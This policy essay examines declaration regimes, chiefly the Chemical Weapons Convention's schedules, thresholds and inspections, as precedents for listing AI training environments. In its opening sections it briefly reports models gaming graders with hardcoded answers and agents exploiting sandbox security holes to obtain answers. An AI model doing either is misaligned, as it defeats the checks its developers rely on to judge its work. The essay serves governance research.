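# Declaration regimes for controlled items as precedents for listing AI training environments

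## What a training environment is and what declaring one would involve

A declaration regime requires people who hold certain items, or carry out certain activities, to tell an authority what they have, where it is and how much there is. Governments run such regimes for toxic chemicals and nuclear material, and in a looser form for some kinds of software. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would let developers build AI tools but not general autonomous agents. An authority enforcing that distinction would need to find out what developers are training their models to do, and one option is to make them declare their training environments. A training environment is software that gives a model a task, lets it act, often with tools, and scores the result so that the developer can use the score in training.

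### From a bug to a weight update

A language model first learns by predicting text, and reinforcement learning usually follows. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program called the grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make successful attempts more likely. In a 2026 FAQ for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, give a code repository with a bug as their first example of a training environment.

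Developers can make such an environment out of almost any software project with a recorded history. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, describes the procedure. An AI agent takes a change that programmers made to a project, restores the code as it was just before, works out what that code needs to run, and writes a set of tests to serve as the grader. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the programmers' fix is applied, and whatever worked before must still work. The agent then packs everything into a container image, a file from which a computer can start the same sealed-off workspace, the sandbox, any number of times. Reflection also removes the project's later history, because a model could look up the fix there.

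Suppose the bug makes a calendar program misread dates. A rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task, begins with a prompt that describes the bug. The model replies with a command, perhaps to list the files. The sandbox runs the command, and the software around the model adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model opens a file, runs the program, gets an error, edits a line and tries again, sometimes for dozens of turns, then submits a patch. In Reflection's set-up, the grader applies the patch in a separate sandbox, so that no other changes the model made to its own sandbox carry over, and runs the tests. A patch that passes scores, say, one point, and one that fails scores zero. Another model then checks the passing patches for signs of cheating, such as answers written into the code to match the tests, and any it flags count as failures.

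How well the sandbox is sealed matters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that during training the company's agents exploited recently disclosed security holes in the software underneath the sandbox and obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages.

A single score gives the training software little to work with, so it compares several rollouts of the same task. A sample configuration in Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026), the launch announcement of a commercial training service, sets the number at 16. DeepSeek's method subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each rollout, and the difference is that rollout's "advantage":

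A_i = r_i − r̄

If four of 16 attempts at the calendar bug pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The training software changes the weights to make the words and commands in the four passing rollouts more probable and those in the other twelve less probable. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reflection's main run used more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, with 110,000 in progress at a time.

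### The tool-only rule

A tool-only rule permits narrow or passive AI systems and forbids general autonomous agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues at length for drawing the line there in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He thinks the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he wants to steer developers towards systems that lack at least one of the three. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a very capable general system can be passive and only answer questions, and a personal assistant may be general and autonomous but not especially intelligent. He proposes strict liability, and in some cases personal criminal liability, for systems with all three properties, safe harbours for the rest, and hard caps on computation.

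The idea has support beyond one author. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the position of a coalition that wants "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" rather than systems that replace people. Two legislative proposals from September 2026 are similar. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause on advanced development. In Britain, Out-Law News reported, a bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, and its sponsor told parliament that such a system would not be a tool. Neither bill is a tool-only rule, because superintelligence is a much higher bar than autonomy. But the British bill would also curtail "precursors", and deciding what counts as a precursor could raise much the same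 dispute as deciding what counts as an agent.

Aguirre's own scheme would count computation rather than environments, because he argues that hardware is scarce and traceable while software "proliferates easily" and "crosses borders trivially". This is a serious objection to listing environments at all, and it comes from someone who wants the rule to work. But a cap on computation limits how much training a developer does, whatever its purpose. The same number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations) could train a model that predicts protein shapes or one that runs a company's accounts unattended. Aguirre also concedes that better algorithms could make computation a poor guide, in which case regulators would need rules about risk or capability.

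### What environments reveal

Environments are attractive as evidence because people can read them, whereas nobody can tell what a model is for by looking through its weights. In an environment, the prompt states the task, the list of tools shows what the model may do, and the grader defines success. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, a practitioner's survey of the field, argues that the environment determines what an agent can learn. For example, a limit of five turns produces different skills from a limit of 600. DeepSeek's work on V4.1-Flash gives this argument some support, since its engineers kept to standard training algorithms and credit "essentially all of the observed gains" to better data and environments.

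However, training on some tasks can improve a model's performance on others. Reflection included no search or browsing tasks in the first 83% of its reinforcement-learning run. Yet between the 27% and 83% marks, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. An inspector who read the environments used in that period would have found mathematics, science and programming, and nothing to indicate that the model was getting better at browsing. So an environment for booking flights is good evidence that a developer wanted an agent that books flights, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the model cannot do it. This is less of a problem for a tool-only rule that forbids *training* general agents than for one that forbids models with general abilities.

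A working criterion for agentic training is reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, use tools and are scored on the outcome. The calendar bug meets this criterion, but a mathematics question does not if the model just writes an answer and a program checks it against the correct one. Reflection gathered over a million mathematics and science questions, most of them presumably of this simpler kind, and trained on those that passed its filters in the same run as its software and terminal tasks. A regulator applying the criterion would therefore have to separate agentic from non-agentic tasks within a single run.

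### Four parts of a declaration regime

Any declaration regime has to settle what it covers (the list), how much a holder may have before they must report it (the threshold), what they must report (the declaration) and how the authority verifies the report (the check). Training environments raise difficult questions about all four.

The first difficulty in listing environments is deciding what counts as one. Barber and Denain found that the industry has no settled distinction between an environment and a task. In coding, one environment often contains a single task, while a replica of a spreadsheet program may contain hundreds. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an online guide, divides every environment into five parts: the task, the store of state (such as files or a database), the tools, the grader, and the scaffold that passes messages between the model and the other parts. A developer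 could change any of these and arguably have a new item. For example, replacing a customer database with a hospital's changes the subject but leaves most of the code unchanged.

A threshold could be set by the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, or by the computation spent on them. Existing AI rules mostly use total FLOP. These measures can easily rank organizations differently. For example, a university group might download a thousand environments and run each a handful of times, while a large developer might run a few hundred for weeks.

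A declaration has to come from someone who knows the facts, and that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. Specialist start-ups, data-labelling companies, software firms and the AI developers' own staff all build environments. Sellers often cannot say how customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used his firm's product for reinforcement learning and how much for generating worked examples. Buyers can also use an environment purely to test a finished model. Environments are therefore dual-use in the ordinary sense of having permitted and forbidden uses, and a list of what a company possesses does not establish what it trained on. The developer knows how it used each environment, but developers bring the work in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

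A check must establish both whether the declared items are as described and whether the holder has left anything out. An inspector could establish much of the first by opening the container and running it. The second is harder to establish for software than for a chemical plant, because a plant is a visible structure. One draft treaty would add restrictions on AI research itself, which suggests that its drafters did not expect declarations to be enough.

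### Cheap, copyable and never finished

Environments cost little, copy perfectly and change constantly, and each of these properties removes something that regimes for physical goods rely on.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a commissioned task at $200 to $2,000, and said $20,000 was possible but rare. A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging service, perhaps $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Payments of this size would leave financial records that an authority could trace.

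Generated environments can cost little to make, which leaves much less spending to trace. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) used a model to write long terminal tasks, which an agent solves by typing commands, starting from 136 existing environments. Generation cost $113.66 and yielded 105 accepted tasks, or about $1.08 each before the cost of evaluation. Lee cites about $4 per environment for another automated system and thinks the bottleneck has moved to the quality of the graders. *Agent World Model* (2026) produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks with little human input beyond 100 scenario names. Training remains expensive. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of about $2,400 in computation per task from Mechanize, a company that builds environments.

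At these prices, the number of environments has grown fast. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 1,827 that an agent generated for general tasks, plus others for code and search. In February 2026 *GLM-5* (2026) reported more than 10,000 for software engineering, and by July *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reported more than 100,000, in 12 programming languages. Reflection collected several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly one million. These counts measure different things (Reflection's includes those mathematics questions), so they are only a rough guide to growth. Even 1,827 environments are more than a team of inspectors could read closely in a short visit.

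People already copy training environments routinely. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where anyone can post or download one. The hub gathered more than 400 environments and tests in two months, according to *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). By February 2026, about 250 contributors had created over 1,000 environments, and users had made more than 100,000 downloads. Each download is a complete working copy, so unlike a shipment of physical goods, it does not reduce the supplier's stock.

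An authority could still search for exact copies of a listed environment. Near-copies are the difficulty, and Reflection's method for removing duplicates from its own data gives an idea of why. Its software breaks each text into every run of seven consecutive characters and divides the number of distinct runs that two texts share by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two training tasks count as duplicates if their similarity score is 0.95 or above. Reflection warns that paraphrases and translations can score low, so a developer could have a model reword a listed task to hide it.

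Developers keep retiring tasks because a task teaches nothing once the model always solves it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks are replaced at a pass rate of around 70%. Developers also revise what they keep. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) turns verified environments into new ones by setting a different task in them, rewriting them or planting faults, and DeepSeek has agents that repair a faulty environment and send it back for another inspection. Reflection calls its task pools "ever-changing". During Beam's four-week run, its engineers changed the mix of tasks five times, added a harder set of software problems near the end, and rewrote the rules for detecting cheating as the model found new ways to cheat. A declaration that was accurate on the first day of that run would have been wrong about the graders, and about much of the training, well before the run ended.

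## The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists and industry declarations

Chemicals, like training environments, are numerous, mostly useful and easy to vary, and governments have been declaring them to an international body for almost thirty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also requires its 193 member states to report what their civilian industries do with certain chemicals and to admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023, and most inspections are now of industry. The OPCW carried out 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them under the industry rules (OPCW, 2025).

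### The three schedules

The treaty sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) into three lists called schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, that have little or no peaceful use and meet one of two further conditions. Either states have made or used the chemical as a weapon, or it poses a high risk because its structure closely resembles that of a chemical already listed, it is lethal or incapacitating enough to serve as a weapon, or it is the precursor for the final step in making one.

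Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a "significant risk" and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of sulfur mustard and also an ingredient of inks and dyes. Schedule 3 lists toxic chemicals and precursors that industry may produce in large quantities, such as phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas and is now used to make plastics.

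Phosgene would rank higher if the schedules were based only on danger. They also reflect commercial volume, because regulating every plastics factory like a nerve-agent laboratory would be very expensive for the industry and the OPCW. States have to weigh the criteria rather than apply them mechanically, so they still argue about where a chemical belongs.

### Generic entries

Some entries in the schedules name one chemical. Others, known as generic entries, describe a structure and cover every molecule that has it.

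The first entry in Schedule 1 is generic, and sarin belongs to it. It describes a core built around a phosphorus atom, with two parts that can vary. One part may be any of four small carbon groups. The other may be any alkyl group (a group made only of carbon and hydrogen) with up to ten carbon atoms. According to the Annex, where an entry gives alkyl groups in this way, every possible combination counts as listed unless the text exempts it. There are 879 ways to arrange up to ten carbon atoms in an alkyl group without rings, so the number of molecules is at least

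4 × 879 = 3,516

The entry also allows rings, which add more. Chemists have probably never made most of these molecules.

A chemist who swaps one of the permitted groups for another therefore gets a molecule that is already in Schedule 1. The controls apply even if nobody has shown that the variant is toxic or knows that it exists.

The drawback of a broad description is that it also covers chemicals of no military interest. National Authority CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, written for Indian companies, identifies six entries in part B of Schedule 2 as families. One covers any molecule outside Schedule 1 with a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom. Some flame retardants fit that description, as does the insecticide fonofos, which the negotiators exempted by name. A new flame retardant with such a bond is a Schedule 2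 chemical from the first batch, although the plant doesn't have to be declared unless it makes more than a tonne a year.

Generic entries also require some chemistry to read. OPCW's *Visual guide to scheduled chemicals and riot control agents*, an aid for diplomats, has a section just on alkyl groups. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, Britain's licensing rules extend beyond the chemicals in Schedule 1 to others that share a chemical structure with them.

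Each family covers only molecules with the same core, though, so someone who changes the core instead of the groups attached to it may end up with a poison that is not on any schedule.

### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies to any toxic chemical, whether or not it is in a schedule.

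The Annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" and that they identify chemicals for verification. The treaty text reproduced by India's National Authority CWC similarly defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part "at any stage" in making a toxic chemical, with a note in parentheses that refers to the schedules only for verification. The treaty's prohibitions therefore depend on the criterion, and the schedules determine only what the OPCW inspects.

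Whether a chemical is listed does not determine whether a particular use of it is legal. The German army used chlorine as a weapon in 1915, and water companies now use it to disinfect drinking water. It is in none of the schedules, and because it contains no carbon, it also falls outside the rules for unlisted organic chemicals described below. A factory that makes only chlorine therefore has nothing to declare to the OPCW, but anyone who fills a shell with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. Thiodiglycol is listed, but shipping it to an ink factory is legal.

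If the Convention banned only the chemicals on its lists, a state could develop a new chemical weapon without breaking the treaty. The Convention closes this loophole by defining chemical weapons by their intended purpose, but inspectors cannot observe intent. It also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with a permitted purpose, which gives inspectors something to measure. For example, the Convention relaxes its notification rule for transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, for medical diagnosis, and a clinic holding a kilogram would struggle to justify it on medical grounds.

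### The thresholds

Parts VI to IX of the Convention's Verification Annex set the amounts that trigger a declaration or an inspection. Part VI, the strictest, covers Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. It must produce them at a single small-scale facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. As exceptions, one other site may also make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and research, medical or pharmaceutical sites may operate under the same limit. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine is exempt from declaration and inspection.

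Part VII, *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* (on the same website), counts what a plant produces, processes or consumes, while Part VIII, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, counts only what it produces. The yearly amounts are as follows.

| Chemical | State must declare the site above | OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
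| Schedule 1, made in a laboratory for research or medicine | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, all others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unlisted organic chemicals at the site together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

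The last two rows come from Part IX, *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, and cover "discrete organic chemicals", which include nearly every separate compound of carbon. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. These chemicals are not suspicious in themselves, but according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016), they must be declared because the plants that make them have "versatile production capabilities". A factory that makes pesticides, for example, might also be able to make chemical weapons. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine for the same reason, since nerve agents and mustard contain these elements. Because these rules are based on what a plant could do, a plant can be subject to inspection even if it has never handled a listed chemical.

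Suppose a plant makes 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol, which is in part B of Schedule 2, for an ink company in 2027. The state does not have to declare the plant, but it must include the 800 kilograms in the national total it reports for that chemical.

That autumn the company decides to make 4 tonnes in 2028. Even a plan must be declared if it is above the one-tonne threshold. By about 1 November the state must give OPCW the plant's name, address and building number, its production capacity, the amount planned, the production periods and the purpose. OPCW cannot yet carry out a routine inspection, which is a visit to a declared site to check that the declaration is correct.

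For 2029 the company plans 12 tonnes, which puts the plant above the ten-tonne threshold for an initial inspection. Orders then collapse, and in 2030 the plant makes only 500 kilograms. It remains open to inspection because Part VII applies to any site that exceeded that threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. The 12 tonnes from 2029 therefore count until the end of 2032.

If the plant made a Schedule 3 chemical instead, its state would have to declare it only if annual output passed 30 tonnes, and the OPCW could inspect it only if output passed 200 tonnes. Only the previous year's output and the next year's expected output would count. The same thresholds would apply to an unlisted organic compound containing fluorine, but only for the previous year's output.

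A company could presumably stay below a threshold by splitting production between several sites. The national totals partly remedy this because they can include plants too small to declare individually.

### The yearly cycle

States report on a fixed timetable, which suits an industry whose equipment takes months to build. By about 31 March they declare what their plants did in the previous year. They forecast the next year's activities by the start of October for Schedule 1 facilities and by the start of November for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. If a company adds something to its Schedule 2 or 3 plans after that, the state must declare it at least five days before the work begins. States must give 180 days' notice of a new Schedule 1 facility or a planned change to an existing one.

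Each state has a national authority that collects companies' figures and forwards them to the OPCW in The Hague. Britain's is an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the office contacts about 350 organisations a year, including universities. The law obliges them to answer and to let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to work with Schedule 1 chemicals also needs a licence from the office, and 11 organisations received one in 2025.

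That year one British organisation declared Schedule 1 activities, nine declared Schedule 2, none declared Schedule 3 and 66 declared unlisted organic chemicals. The report also counts 253 organisations that supplied figures for the national totals because their activities were below the thresholds. Britain sets no minimum for those figures, so the authority spends much of its effort on companies that the OPCW will never visit. The number declaring unlisted organic chemicals had fallen by more than half from 153 in 1998.

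Many states submit their declarations late, even though the Convention is nearly three decades old and has close to universal membership. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states with something to declare, and six with nothing, that met the deadline of 31 March 2026. A year earlier, for the 2024 declarations, the figures were 69 and seven. Another 21 states with activities to report for 2024 missed the deadline, so about a quarter of that year's declarations were late. Kuwait sent its declaration on 30 March 2026, almost exactly a year late.

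OPCW can also check states' figures against each other, since an export from one state should appear as an import in another. According to OPCW, states declared 807 above-threshold transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023, and the two states' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70%. Most of these disagreements are probably innocent. An exporter may record a shipment in December that the buyer records in January, or the two may classify a mixture differently. But so many disagreements would make an actual diversion hard to spot. Reporting of Schedule 1 transfers was much better, and both states had notified and declared 28 of the 29. The small number of transfers probably helps, as does the rule that both states must usually notify OPCW 30 days before the shipment.

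### A routine inspection

For Schedule 2, OPCW chooses the site according to the risk posed by the chemical and the plant, and keeps the date unpredictable. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals, a computer picks sites at random, with weights for geography and for what OPCW knows about each site. The treaty also limits how many of these random inspections one state can receive in a year. If a state has declared N such sites, the limit is

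the smaller of 20 and 3 + 0.05N

A state with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. The limit rises to 20 at 340 sites and goes no higher, so a state with 1,000 sites has at most 2% of them inspected in a year.

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, it gives at least 120 hours' notice and inspectors may stay for up to 24 hours. Five days would be enough time to delete any number of files, but a chemical plant's operator could not easily remove its reactors and pipework, or every trace of what was in them.

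At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors must establish that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there, that the declared amounts are correct, and that none of the Schedule 2 chemical has gone to a prohibited use. They concentrate on the declared plant, where they can follow the process from the arrival of raw materials, along the feed lines and past the reaction vessels, to storage and waste treatment. They compare what they see with the plant's records and can take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. At Schedule 3 sites and sites that make unlisted organic chemicals, inspectors see records only if they and the host state agree that access would help the inspection.

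OPCW's latest published totals are for the end of 2024.

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 11 |

Nearly nine in ten of the sites open to inspection qualify because they make unlisted organic chemicals. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would need about 32 years to inspect each of those sites once, and two and a half years to inspect each Schedule 1 facility once. Inspectors carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, the worst years of the pandemic, and has not fully recovered. The UK government was still asking for a return to 241 a year in its *Statement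 to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

The 200 inspections in 2024 left no unresolved doubts about compliance, which OPCW calls "uncertainties", though eleven raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 of the 200, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Errors in declarations also led inspectors to three sites that should not have been open to inspection. Routine inspections are evidently good at finding clerical mistakes. They are weaker evidence that nobody is cheating, because hosts have advance notice, inspectors took samples on only six of the 200 visits, and every visit was to a site that a state had chosen to declare. Inspectors can visit an undeclared site only through a challenge inspection, which another state must request.

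### Trade secrets

Information about a chemical company's output, capacity and customers is valuable to its competitors, some of which are based in other member states. The Convention protects this information in several ways.

The Convention requires less detail where the risk is lower. States declare exact amounts for Schedule 2 chemicals, but for Schedule 3 they choose a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. For unlisted organic chemicals, they give one broad range for the whole site and do not have to name the chemicals.

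The Convention also restricts what OPCW passes on. Part VII entitles any member state to request the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their addresses, main activities and chemicals, but not the amounts, production capacity or kinds of customer. National authorities can send their declarations through an encrypted exchange, which had 126 active users from 66 states at the end of 2024.

A facility agreement usually sets out in advance what inspectors may do at a Schedule 2 plant. If there is no agreement, or if the plant makes unlisted organic chemicals, the state can use managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors see that protect secrets while still letting them check compliance. The list of areas open to inspection refers to the "external aspect" of the reaction vessels, so inspectors may look at a vessel without learning exactly what happens inside it. At Schedule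 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals, samples can go to an outside laboratory only if an ambiguity remains and the state consents.

States can keep even basic facts out of public view. Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and one of them asked OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. OPCW's report on 2024 still refers to it only as "a State Party". This confidentiality presumably makes companies and governments more willing to declare, but outsiders cannot check the figures and have to rely on OPCW.

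### Adding to the list

Amending the Convention requires a special conference and ratification, but Article XV provides a quicker route for technical changes, including changes to the schedules. Any member state can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, then makes a recommendation, which stands if no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

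States first used this route to add chemicals after the attack in Salisbury, England. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Novichoks lay outside all the families in Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them, and Russia made a separate proposal. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They added three families and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. One of the families consists of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that the Annex had not changed in this way since the Convention came into force.

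The delay is longer if counted from when the chemicals became public knowledge. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, published structures in a book in 2008, and states did not amend the schedules for another decade. They had some reason for caution, since anyone who sees a poison added to a public list learns that it works.

Under the general purpose criterion, the poison used in Salisbury was already a chemical weapon on the day of the attack, but Schedule 1's limits and reporting duties did not cover it until June 2020. Before then, a laboratory could have made a few hundred grams for research without its government having to file a Schedule 1 declaration.

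## Challenge inspections and Syria's false declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on challenge inspections to find what a state has left out of its declaration. The power to request one is among the most intrusive in any arms control treaty, and no state is known to have used it. OPCW inspectors found undeclared chemical weapons in Syria in May 2026 with the support of a new government.

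### Who can ask and who can refuse

Article IX of the Convention, reproduced in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every member state the right to request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another. The OPCW's own staff have no such right. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General reminded member states that his staff could not start an investigation themselves.

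The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council. It must specify the accused state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the parts of the Convention it suspects the state of breaking, and the information behind that suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until the Director-General needs it to notify the accused state, which must happen at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

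The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and only by a three-quarters majority of all 41 members:

41 × 3/4 = 30.75, so 31 votes

Members who abstain or stay away therefore help the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to block it.

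Under Article IX, the accused state "shall permit" the inspection. The accuser is entitled to send an observer, whom the accused state may turn away, but the final report will record the refusal. The accused state can also negotiate the boundary of the site and what inspectors see inside.

### Reaching the site

Part X of the Verification Annex, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets these deadlines for an undeclared site, counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry:

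| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after | The state brings the team to the perimeter, and the team starts watching the exits |
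| 108 hours after | The state lets the team inside |

The accusing state draws the perimeter around the area to be inspected. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence. The accused state can propose a different line, but that line must enclose the whole requested area, so an objection can delay the inspectors but can't shrink the perimeter. If the accused state and the inspectors don't agree within 72 hours at the site, the accused state's line stands. While they wait, the inspectors can take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

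In a challenge inspection, a state can keep inspectors out for up to 120 hours after learning which site they want to see, which is as long as the minimum notice for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. But the inspectors spend much of that time at the site's perimeter, where they photograph and log traffic and can check vehicles as they leave. People and private cars may leave unsearched, so someone could carry out a drive holding thousands of training environments in a pocket.

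### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the state and the inspectors negotiate managed access. Under Part X, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through measures such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

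In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. It has the right to protect national security but may not use that right to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and may not collect information that is clearly irrelevant.

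A state can limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the three schedules or their breakdown products. Before states added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2020, a laboratory working under this limit could have analysed a sample containing a Novichok and reported nothing. A state can also log off its computers, which does little harm to an inspection for nerve agents but would hide the software that inspectors of AI training had come to see.

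The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection's end. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the state gave, so obstruction is recorded even when inspectors find no chemicals. The Council then considers whether the accused state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the costs.

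### Why no state has asked

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection between the Convention's entry into force and late November 2026. A secret inspection is unlikely, because the request goes to the whole Council and the final report to every member state. At successive review conferences, member states have asked the OPCW's staff to maintain or improve their ability to carry out a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

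There have also been plenty of accusations. In November 2018 Kenneth Ward, the US ambassador to the OPCW, accused Iran of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme. He said that Iran had failed to report a capacity to fill aerial bombs and had sent chemical munitions to Libya in the 1980s. He also accused it of pursuing chemicals that act on the central nervous system, for offensive use. Iran, which had itself suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, denied the charges. The United States repeated its concerns in later compliance reports but never requested an inspection. The title of a November 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, indicates that the worry persists.

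One likely reason for holding back is that a request reveals intelligence. The accuser must explain its suspicion and, if possible, give the site's position to the nearest second, which is about 30 metres of latitude. Those details might let the accused work out whether the information came from a satellite, an intercepted call or an informant. The munitions in Libya were safer to discuss because they were decades old and outside Iran, but that also meant they did not point to a building in Iran to inspect. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the treaty calls for "all appropriate information", which leaves the accuser some discretion, and governments often publish intelligence when it suits them.

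The fear that inspectors would find no violation seems a stronger explanation in Iran's case. They could fail to establish one because the accusation was wrong, because the state had moved the evidence, or because the evidence was ambiguous. Some drugs that act on the central nervous system are anaesthetics, so if inspectors found a few grams in a research laboratory, Iran could give a medical explanation. Applying the general purpose criterion would then depend on Iran's intention, which nobody could observe. The United States would have damaged its credibility, and perhaps exposed an informant, for a report that Iran could quote in its own defence.

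Political protection is a weaker explanation than it may seem, because an accused state's allies would need 31 votes to block the inspection. They have more influence afterwards, since the Council needs a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions and vetoes can stop the United Nations (UN) Security Council from imposing sanctions. An accuser may reasonably doubt that even a damning report would lead to a penalty.

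Article IX also gives states gentler options. One state can question another, directly or through the Council, and the other must answer within 10 days. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own. If a state is not satisfied with the answers it gets through the Council, it can ask for a group of experts to examine the matter, and later for a special session of the Council or of all member states.

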